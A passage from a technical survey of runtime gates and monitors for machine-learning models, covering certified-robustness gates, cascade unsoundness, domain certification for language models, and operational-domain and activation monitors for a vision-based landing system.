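The margin test refuses an input if its margin is below √2·*L* times the required radius. This is equivalent to refusing an input whose certified radius is below the required radius, so the difference between the SortNet columns probably comes from a looser constant in the older calculation. Even in the better column, the gate refuses more than half of ordinary images at a radius of 0.5.

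The column with an estimated *L* needs a separate warning because a gate built on such an estimate may work well in practice but is not sound. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from the input and a deliberately altered copy of it. On VGG16 their gate refused every attack they tried, but their proof covers only 62 to 83 percent of those attacks, depending on the radius and the version of the gate. Checking whether the proof covers a particular attack requires the unaltered original, which a system in use doesn't have.

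Training a model on attacked images can reduce how often a gate refuses clean ones. When the group trained VGG16 this way, one version of their gate refused 32.2 percent of clean images at a radius of 0.5, down from 93.6 percent, and still caught at least 99 percent of attacks.

The choice of noise also affects how often a smoothed detector abstains. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two kinds of noise on a data set of network traffic. The smoothed detectors abstained on 44 to 68 percent of inputs with the same noise in every direction, but on only 8 to 14 percent with noise fitted to the traffic. On another data set, the smoothed classifier was right only 30 to 42 percent of the time even before counting abstentions, a problem that a lower abstention rate can't fix.

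Certified accuracy does not give the refusal rate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, report that ordinary smoothing certified 39.17 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a radius of 0.5. The other 60.83 percent includes inputs without a large enough certificate, which a gate would refuse, and inputs certified with the wrong label, which it would answer wrongly. A developer should report these two shares separately. *Robust Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that leaving out abstentions overstates the guarantee. The same CIFAR-10 model had a certified accuracy of only 23.95 percent on a newer test set collected to resemble the original. Its certificates were still valid, but fewer inputs received one with the right label.

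### Filters that invalidate the certificate

A gate can also lose the guarantee of the certificate it depends on. When Zhang and colleagues tested a smoothing gate on VGG16 at a radius of 0.1, it caught only 53 percent of attacks, even though smoothing certificates are valid. The likely reason is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, while the system's answers came from the original network. A stricter version that also compared the two models' labels caught 95 percent of attacks but refused 93.8 percent of clean images.

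Khilji and colleagues studied a subtler mistake. Some smoothing systems discard noisy copies that the classifier is unsure about and count only the remaining votes. Suppose the filter discards nine copies in ten, and one label gets 90 percent of the remaining votes. The system then puts 0.9 into the radius formula, but the probability that a copy both survives the filter and gets that label is only 0.09. The fact about Gaussian noise applies to the 0.09 but not to the 0.9, because the share of surviving copies changes as the input moves.

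In a one-dimensional example from their paper, filtering makes the certified radius too large. The noise has standard deviation 1, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. For an input at −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

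The repair keeps the filter and changes the arithmetic. Discarded copies stay in the total, so the two labels have probabilities of 0.184 and 0.136. Half the difference between their Φ⁻¹ values is exactly 0.1, the true distance to the boundary. (The uncorrected formula remains valid if the set of retained copies is convex, but a filter on confidence rarely produces such a set.)

On CIFAR-10, a published model had a certified accuracy of 39.17 percent at a radius of 0.5 without any filter. With a filter that kept only copies with confidence above 0.9, the uncorrected formula gave 60.07 percent, but the sound calculation gave 32.02 percent, about 7 percentage points lower than without the filter. The group also searched for label changes inside the uncorrected radii and confirmed them for 12 of 128 images.

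### Why cascades are unsound

A cascade tries several models in a fixed order until one can certify the input, then returns that model's label. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that a cascade may not be robust even if every model's certificate is sound.

The counterexample needs only two models. To illustrate it with numbers, let inputs be positions on a line, and let each certificate guarantee a stable label within a distance of 1. Model A labels everything below 1.5 "go" and everything above it "stop", so it can certify inputs at least 1 away from 1.5. Model B labels every input "stop" and can certify them all. At 0.4, model A certifies "go", so the cascade answers "go". At 0.6, model A is too close to its boundary to certify, so the cascade uses model B's answer, "stop". Each certificate is true of its own model, but the cascade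 gives opposite certified answers to inputs only 0.2 apart.

The problem also occurs in real networks. Mangal and colleagues tested published cascades for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In the worst case, they found a nearby input with a different label for 88.87 percent of the images that the cascade had labelled correctly and certified. One MNIST cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 96.33 percent but an accuracy under attack of 11.17 percent. The best single model in that cascade had a sound certified accuracy of 95.54 percent, so using the cascade instead gave up a real guarantee for an apparent gain of less than one point. The CIFAR-10 cascades did better, with nearby inputs changing the label for 2.7 to 17.7 percent of certified images.

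Mangal and colleagues proposed a weighted vote as a replacement. Each model has a fixed weight, and the label with the most weight wins. The ensemble certifies the winner only if

> certified weight for the winner > all uncertified weight + certified weight for any one rival

This rule is sound because a model that certifies its label at an input must give the same label everywhere within the radius. Only the uncertified models can change their votes, and the rule already covers the worst case, in which they all switch to the strongest rival. With three equally weighted models, two certified votes for "stop" produce a certificate because the one uncertified vote can't outweigh them. One certified vote for "stop", one for "go" and one uncertified vote produce no certificate.

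Although the weighted vote was sound, its certified accuracy on the published models was generally no higher than that of its most heavily weighted model, which usually received almost all the weight. A vote needs models to certify the same inputs, but these rarely did, because their developers had trained each later model on inputs the earlier ones couldn't certify. Mangal and colleagues showed that three models with 50 percent certified accuracy each could reach 75 percent together if every pair overlapped on the right inputs, but they had no training method that achieves this.

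### Certify the whole system

The earlier proof for gated systems covers only properties of a single input and its output. Robustness compares the outputs for two inputs, so the proof fails when the gate accepts one input and refuses the other. The certificate therefore has to cover the model, the gate and the fallback together.

If the fallback is a second classifier, the system becomes a cascade, and the first classifier's certificate no longer describes what the system does. A fallback that gives no competing label is safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a further identity check for face recognition and a safe stop for a car. With such fallbacks, a small alteration can turn an answer into a refusal but not into a different automatic answer. An attacker may still want refusals, so the system must be able to handle many of them.

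### What a gate can do against deliberate attack

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, although many researchers have hoped it would be much easier. Suppose a gated classifier labels an original input correctly, and either correctly labels or refuses every altered version within distance *ε*. Then one can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within *ε*/2 and never refuses.

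The new classifier runs the gated classifier on an altered input and returns the label if the gate accepts. If the gate refuses, the new classifier searches within *ε*/2 of the altered input for any input that the gate accepts and returns that input's label. The search must succeed, because the original is within *ε*/2 and the gate accepts it. Any input the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of the altered input, so it is within *ε* of the original and its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

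The search is too slow for practical use, but the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. If so, a strong claim about detection should be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust within *ε*/2 becomes a gated classifier that is robust within *ε* if the gate refuses any input that has a differently labelled input within *ε*/2. This is the gate described at the start of the section, with *r* = *ε*/2. If the gate accepts both the original and the altered version, the point halfway between them is within *r* of each, so all three have the same label. A gate that requires a radius *r* therefore protects an original input out to 2*r*, provided that the original would itself pass the gate. However, the gate also sends clean inputs without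 a certificate to the fallback.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors, none of which had a certificate. For 12, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was reported to have 75 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against alterations of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector. Certified systems fit the theory much better. A certified classifier reached 39 percent at one distance, and a certified detector reached 37 percent at twice that distance.

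To check a gate's claimed robustness to deliberate attack, an evaluator can subtract the rates at which the gate refuses clean inputs and misses attacks from the model's accuracy, then compare the result with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers at half the claimed distance. If the gate's result is far higher, its test probably used weak attacks.

### Keeping a language model on topic

A guarantee that covers only small changes to an input is of little use for a language model, since an attacker can write any prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the probability of a given off-topic answer for every possible prompt. Its method, VALID, checks the model's answer, so it isn't an input gate.

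VALID uses two models. The main model *L* is a capable language model that writes the answers. The guide *G* is a much smaller model trained only on text about the permitted topic. For a prompt *x*, VALID works as follows:

1. Sample an answer *y* from the main model, and let *N* be its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.
2. Accept the answer if log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*)/*G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, where *k* is a threshold chosen in advance.
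3. Otherwise, sample again, up to *T* times in all. If no answer passes, abstain.

The probability that this system, *M*, gives the answer *y* then satisfies, for every prompt *x*,

> *M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The bound holds because an answer can pass only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), so a single attempt produces it with at most that probability. Making *T* attempts multiplies the bound by at most *T*. The guide never receives the prompt, so no prompt can raise the bound. The bound covers the main model, the check and the repeated attempts as one system.

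In the group's medical test, *k* = 5.35 best separated on-topic from off-topic answers. With that setting, *T* = 1 and a 20-token answer, the bound is about 10⁻²⁸ if the guide gives each token a probability of 0.001, as it might for an unfamiliar subject. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, the bound is far above 1 and restricts nothing, which is what the developer wants for on-topic answers. The bound is below 1 when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is below about 0.025.

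Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With *k* set so that the system refused 10 percent of on-topic answers, 95 percent of off-topic test answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. For medical questions, the main model had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. On PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, the unrestricted model scored 73.4 percent. With VALID, a question counted as correct only if the model got it right and VALID would accept the correct written answer. The score fell to 66.7 percent when every off-topic test answer had to have a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7 percent when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

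Each bound applies to a single answer, and there are too many possible off-topic answers to add up their bounds. The group instead checks the worst case in a finite test set. For a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year, they suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for one particular answer, but if a million different off-topic answers each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service would give one of them about every 100 seconds.

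The guide also evaluates an answer without access to the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the same answer could pass when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which gives the guide more information. Even then, a small guide often can't distinguish a statement from its opposite, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but doesn't ensure that its advice is correct.

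## Building a gate for camera images

A robustness certificate covers only small alterations of one photograph, and gates that require such a certificate refuse many ordinary images. An engineer who relies on a camera usually needs a broader gate that keeps the model from acting on images from conditions its developers didn't plan for. The planned conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has adopted the term for AI components and lists environment, geography and time of day among the conditions.

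### Why pixels allow no exact test

An ODD is written in phrases such as "clear daylight" or "the runway is fully visible", but an image is stored as a list of brightness values. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define the ODD of an image model as the set of all images that comply with such phrases. Nobody can turn that definition into a formula on pixel values. A program that could tell for certain whether a runway is fully visible would already do much of the network's task. Dario and colleagues note that engineers often use machine learning because they can't specify the domain completely but can collect examples of it.

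In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) add that the ODD often exists only implicitly, in the collected data. The part that engineers write down is usually looser than the real ODD. A rule such as "daytime, below 80 kilometres an hour" admits every intended condition, but it also admits a daytime snowstorm that nobody thought to exclude. A sound gate needs a rule that never admits an unintended condition, even if it leaves out some intended ones.

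### From operating conditions to measurable limits

Engineers therefore look for quantities that other sensors can measure. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in an image taken during landing, so that the aircraft can work out its position. Their ODD has four conditions:

1. The runway has its distinctive markings.
2. The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
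3. The runway is fully visible in the image.
4. It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

The approach cone turns the second condition into six numbers. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and three give its attitude, meaning the way it is tilted and turned:

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
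| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The training data came from LARD, a public collection of landing images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, or 64 percent, lay inside the cone. The group discarded the rest, trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation.

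Separate ranges can't express how one condition depends on another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between them its ontology. For example, a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The approach cone has only a taxonomy, so it permits a roll of 10 degrees both at 150 metres from the runway and at 5 kilometres.

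Experts find such relations hard to write down, so Christensen, Köster and colleagues derive them from recorded operating conditions. Each record *xᵢ* becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function *αᵢ*, which is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these functions into one score:

> *α(x)* = 1 − (1 − *α₁(x)*)(1 − *α₂(x)*)…(1 − *α_N(x)*)

A condition *x* counts as inside the ODD if *α(x)* reaches a threshold. Suppose there is one parameter, with records at 0 and 1 and a width of 0.5 for each bell. The score is 0.85 at *x* = 0.5 and 0.14 at *x* = 2, so with a threshold of 0.5, the value between the records counts as inside the ODD and the distant one does not. If engineers also have records from outside the ODD, the method narrows nearby bells until all of those records score below the threshold.

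The method sets the threshold according to the share of conditions it is allowed to exclude wrongly. This limits needless refusals, but the accepted region can still contain unsuitable conditions that nobody recorded. The method also needs measured parameters, so it can tighten a rule on position and weather but doesn't provide a test on pixels.

### Three targets for a monitor

A monitor can check for three different things. An ODD monitor checks whether the system is in its intended operating conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. A model-scope monitor tries to detect whether the model is wrong on this input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model *f* as

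> *D_f* = { *x* : *f(x)* = Ω(*x*) }

where Ω(*x*) is the right answer for *x*. This set is different for every model, and retraining changes it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for European cars to show how ODD, OOD and model-scope monitors differ. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The model may have failed to learn a third sign that was in the training data because of how its developers set up the training. An ODD monitor should catch the Chinese sign and an OOD monitor should catch the rare European one, but only a model-scope monitor is designed to catch the third.

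The model can also be right about unusual images. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 percent. It is unclear at which step the photographs leave the training distribution, and a monitor that rejected every photograph from the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

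Model scope has an exact definition, but a monitor can only estimate it at runtime because the correct answer is not available. Developers can still measure how well the monitor performs on labelled images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses model scope as its standard, so a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is in distribution.

Many published "OOD detectors" examine the model's internal values or its outputs. Dario and colleagues classify these as model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from a fault in the model. They reserve the term OOD monitor for methods that examine only the input and related sensor data. Their landing system runs three monitors in series, with an ODD monitor and an OOD monitor before the network and a model-scope monitor after it.

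### An ODD monitor from position and attitude

The ODD monitor accepts an image only if all six parameters are within the cone. The position is assumed to come from a GPS-like sensor and the attitude from an inertial sensor, so the monitor never analyzes the image itself.

This monitor is a sound gate for the cone if the readings are exact. Otherwise, an engineer can restore soundness by narrowing each range at both ends by the largest possible sensor error. For example, if the lateral angle may be off by 0.2 degrees, the rule would accept readings from −3.8 to 3.8 degrees.

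The rule still covers only one of the four conditions. LARD does not record weather or lighting, so Dario and colleagues could not check the fourth condition, and a foggy image taken from inside the cone passes.

### An OOD monitor from four image properties

The OOD monitor reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The group built it in three steps:

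1. Compute the four numbers for every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, to each number separately.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example 1 percent.

At runtime, the monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers is outside its limits. If the limits cut off 1 percent at each end, the monitor should reject at most about 8 percent of images that resemble the training set. It rejected 19.1 percent of the ordinary test images. The test set covers 79 new runways and includes images from outside the cone, so the group's 22 training runways probably cover too narrow a range of landing scenery.

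Checking the numbers one at a time also misses unusual combinations. Dark images and images full of edges may each be normal, even though the training data contains no dark images full of edges. Dario and colleagues chose this simple approach to illustrate the principle, and they mention more complex multi-dimensional methods.

### A model-scope monitor from boxes around activations

The third monitor uses activations, the numbers that a network's neurons compute on the way to an answer. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, assume that a network's late layers produce similar activations for inputs of the same class. Their method records the range of these activations:

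1. Run the trained network on the training inputs and record the activations at a late layer.
2. Keep only inputs that the network classified correctly, and sort them by class.
3. Group similar activations within each class into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
5. At runtime, accept the answer only if the activations lie in a box for the class that the network predicted.

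In the paper's small example, the layer has two neurons. Four training inputs of one class give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. When the network predicts this class for a new input, the monitor accepts the prediction if the activations are (0.45, 0.50), which is inside the box, and rejects it if they are (0.20, 0.40), which is outside.

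The check is fast because it compares each neuron's value with two stored numbers. Monitoring four layers for 10,000 images of handwritten digits took Henzinger and colleagues about two seconds on a laptop. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one test with five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, enlarging them by 9 percent removed all false alarms but made the monitor miss some unfamiliar digits.

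Leaving out misclassified training inputs keeps the boxes tight. Guérin and colleagues found that a network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that the activations of those images were often far from the rest of their class. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving them out raised the average share of errors that the box monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, and about 68 percent of refusals were justified either way.

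Engineers can also store which neurons are on or off instead of the neurons' exact ranges. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) did this for a digit classifier with an error rate of 1.19 percent. The strictest version refused every image whose pattern had not occurred in training. It refused 7.66 percent of images, and the classifier had misclassified 10.7 percent of those. This caught about 69 percent of all errors and reduced the error rate among accepted images to 0.4 percent. Another version also accepted patterns that differed from a training pattern in up to two neurons, and it refused only 0.6 percent of images. The classifier had misclassified almost a third of those, but this version caught only 16 percent of all errors and left the error rate at 1.0 percent. Developers who report only the share of refused images that were misclassified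 can make the weaker monitor look better.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more selective check for landing systems. Developers first determine which meaningful internal features the network's answer relies on. The monitor then discards an answer if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

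Dario and colleagues applied the box method to their network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 that draws rectangles around the runways it finds. They built the boxes from activations in the last layer before the output, using only correct detections.

### Results on landing images

The group tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images, each with one runway. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway or drew a false rectangle. A rectangle was correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least 70 percent of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of images.

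Two measures describe what a monitor leaves and what it costs. Residual hazard is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share of all images on which the model is right and the monitor refuses. Both use all images as the denominator, so residual hazard falls whenever a monitor refuses more, even if it picks images at random. To correct for this, divide the residual hazard by the share of images accepted. The last column does so:

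| Monitors | Refused | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Cone rule | 20.5% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 10.6% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and properties | 34.9% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Cone and boxes | 27.7% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
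| Properties and boxes | 27.3% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, to 10.5 percent. But the system accepts only 59.2 percent of images, so the error rate among accepted images is 17.7 percent (0.105/0.592), only slightly lower than the rate without monitors. Refusing 40.8 percent of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 12.0 percent.

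The activation boxes catch more errors for the number of images they refuse. They refuse 10.6 percent of images, and 38 percent of those are errors, nearly twice the 20.2 percent that random refusal would give. Of the images refused based on image properties, 21.5 percent are errors, which a test of this size can't distinguish from random refusal. Adding the image properties to the other two monitors brings no benefit on these images, because the system refuses another 13 percent of them while the error rate among accepted images stays about the same.

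The cone rule also looks close to random, at 22.4 percent, but that is a weaker criticism of it because the rule is meant to keep the system within its ODD. The network happened to be almost as accurate outside the cone as inside, and availability cost counts every correct answer outside the cone as a loss, although the developers never intended the system to work there.

The published figures also suggest a simple improvement, which is to refuse any image on which the network draws no rectangle. The network found 78.1 percent of runways, and 86.9 percent of its rectangles were correct. With one runway per image, these figures imply that it drew no rectangle on at least 10 percent of images. (They also imply errors on at least 21.9 percent of images, slightly more than the reported 20.2 percent, perhaps because the confidence thresholds differed.) Activation boxes built from detections cannot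 check images that have no detection. Every image inside this ODD contains a runway, so the rule would never discard a correct answer there, and it might remove a large part of the residual hazard.

Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Gaussian noise and frosted blur

In a second experiment, the group altered the test images but left the position and attitude unchanged, so the cone rule could not react. Two of the alterations were Gaussian noise and frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Each had three levels:

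| Alteration | Errors with no monitor | Image properties: refused | Image properties: errors among accepted | Boxes: refused | Boxes: errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 31.9% | 99.8% | almost none accepted | 15.3% | 33.1% |
| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 100% | none accepted | 18.3% | 68.9% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 100% | none accepted | 13.2% | 88.6% |
| Frosted blur, small | 27.2% | 19.6% | 27.4% | 14.1% | 26.0% |
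| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 40.6% | 17.0% | 39.3% |
| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 71.7% | 43.8% | 18.7% | 39.9% |

The image-property monitor rejects almost every noisy image, probably because noise adds edges and entropy throughout the picture. This removes all the errors, but at the small noise level, 68% of the discarded answers are correct.

Frosted blur at the small and medium levels hardly changes the refusal rate, which was 19.1 percent for unaltered images. At the medium level the network's errors nearly double, but the four properties mostly stay within their limits. The network is slightly more likely to be wrong on the images the monitor accepts than on the average image. A developer who tested only with noise would have concluded that this monitor catches every damaged image.

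The activation boxes perform badly on noisy images. At the large noise level, they refuse only 13.2 percent of images, mostly ones the network got right. One likely reason is again that the network finds no runway in a very noisy image, so the boxes have nothing to check. Dario and colleagues also point out that a disturbance that affects the network affects any monitor that depends on its internal values. They recommend first removing clearly unusual images with an OOD monitor, then using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

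How well a monitor performs on fog depends on the target it is judged against. At the largest fog level, the network was still right on 70.7 percent of images, while the image-property monitor refused 94.7 percent. This is a poor result for availability. But fog is outside the ODD, which requires clear weather, so the monitor served as the weather sensor that the system lacked.

### Unusual images and wrong answers

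Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a poor substitute for detecting errors. To test this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, using labels that marked which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it on 27 sets of unusual images, with two networks for each set. Even when the unusual images showed entirely new classes, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments, and all the missed errors were on ordinary images. It missed more errors when the unusual images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately attacked, and it also rejected many correct answers. The group also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were scored on detecting unusual images or on detecting errors.

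They propose keeping the existing methods but scoring each by the errors it catches on test sets that include unusual images. This works only to the extent that the test sets represent future errors. In the landing experiment, the activation boxes caught few of the errors caused by noise, which is a reason to keep a separate OOD monitor as well.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that detectors based on a classifier's internal features or output scores do not measure the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors measure how far the input's features are from those in training, and score-based detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about the label.

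In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A feature-based detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Output scores were unreliable too. Across 14 image models, detectors that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a probability above 95 percent to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

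Li, Lu and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10 percent.
- An extra "other" class worked only for things similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a classifier for keyboards and porcupines put bottles in the "other" class but not hamsters.
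- Combining several models helps less as training data grows, because the models come to agree with one another, even on unfamiliar inputs.
- Larger models and more data helped, but only slowly. The group trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. On difficult images, even with the features of a very large model, it ranked the unfamiliar image as the more familiar of a pair more than 5 percent of the time.

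Estimating how common an input is in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a detector that has only the familiar distribution must treat them alike. But 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the unfamiliar one.

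Part of this objection is weaker if the purpose is to prevent errors. Many familiar photographs show several objects, so a classifier rightly gives low confidence to any single label. An OOD detector should not reject such a photograph, but a gate may reasonably do so. The dog is a harder case because the network mislabels it as a cat and its activations look like those of a cat. Calling the detector a model-scope monitor does not help it distinguish the dog from a cat.

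### When OOD detection is learnable

Detectors of this kind normally learn from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues study when this can succeed. The paper extends their award-winning *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call the problem learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

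They prove that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. The reason is that the same training images, including some with light mist, could come from two different worlds. In one, misty images in use almost always come from familiar scenes, while in the other they mostly come from scenes of an unknown kind. The best detector accepts misty images in the first world and refuses them in the second, but an algorithm receives the same training data in both, so it can't produce the best detector for both.

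Detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has finitely many values. But there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images with 3,072 values of 256 levels each, so the result gives no practical assurance that a real training set is large enough. Their more useful result is that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

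Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this theory more pessimistic than practice warrants. They let the amount of training data needed vary from case to case, instead of requiring one amount to suffice for all. Several problems that were impossible under the stricter requirement then become learnable, and they provide algorithms for them. However, the amount needed may depend on the unfamiliar data, which engineers don't have at design time.

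### What a learned gate can claim

A sound gate supports a claim about the inputs it accepts, while a learned gate usually supports one about the inputs it refuses. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call their activation monitor sound because it warns only when an input's activation pattern is unlike those recorded from correct training answers. This property is useful, but it is the reverse of soundness for a gate, because the monitor can still accept an input that the model gets wrong. Henzinger and colleagues similarly note that activations inside a class's box don't prove that the input belongs to that class.

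Activation boxes can become part of a sound gate if a proof uses them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe how a verifier can start at the monitored layer and analyse only the rest of the network, so it doesn't have to analyse the enormous number of possible images. The verifier tries to prove that no activations inside the box lead to an unsafe output. At runtime, the gate accepts an image only if its activations lie in that box. If the proof succeeds, the verified region is the set of all images whose activations lie in the box, and the gate tests exactly whether an image belongs to it.

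Suppose the rest of the network computes twice the first activation minus the second. For activations inside the two-neuron box from earlier, the output lies between 0.09 and 0.59, so a proof that the output never exceeds 0.6 holds for every image the gate accepts. If an engineer later enlarges the box to reduce false alarms, the proof no longer covers every accepted image, so any enlargement has to happen before verification.

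Such a proof restricts the output but does not show that it is correct. If a photograph of a car park produces activations inside the box, the output is also below 0.6. A verifier cannot check from activations alone that the reported position matches the real runway, because that depends on what was in front of the camera.

To assess correctness, an engineer has to rely on a statistical estimate from labelled images, such as the 17.7 percent error rate among accepted landing images. That estimate comes from synthetic pictures of 79 runways, and it applies to a real camera at another airport only if the images there follow the same distribution.

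## Checking assumptions about the distribution of inputs

A gate that judges one input at a time can't check whether the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the labelled sample, because a distribution also describes how often each kind of input occurs. Every image from a rainy week may resemble some image in the sample, but if rain was rare in the sample, the error rate measured on it no longer applies.

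In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns to refuse inputs it is unsure about, on eight handwritten lowercase letters. On ordinary letters it refused 21.08 percent and had an error rate of 0.02 percent. They then took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. These copies made up half of a new test set, and ordinary letters made up the other half. SelectiveNet refused 24.04 percent of this set, hardly more than before, and its error rate rose to 76.78 percent, a figure that probably covers only the copies. Each copy looks like a normal letter, so the only suspicious sign is that thousands of nearly identical ones arrive.

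### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and an engineer has 999 labelled images that played no part in training:

1. For each of these calibration images, compute a score, here the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
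2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest, say 1.2 metres.
3. For a new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres.

With *n* calibration examples and a permitted miss rate *α*, the guarantee is

> Pr(*Y*ₙ₊₁ ∈ *C*(*X*ₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − *α*

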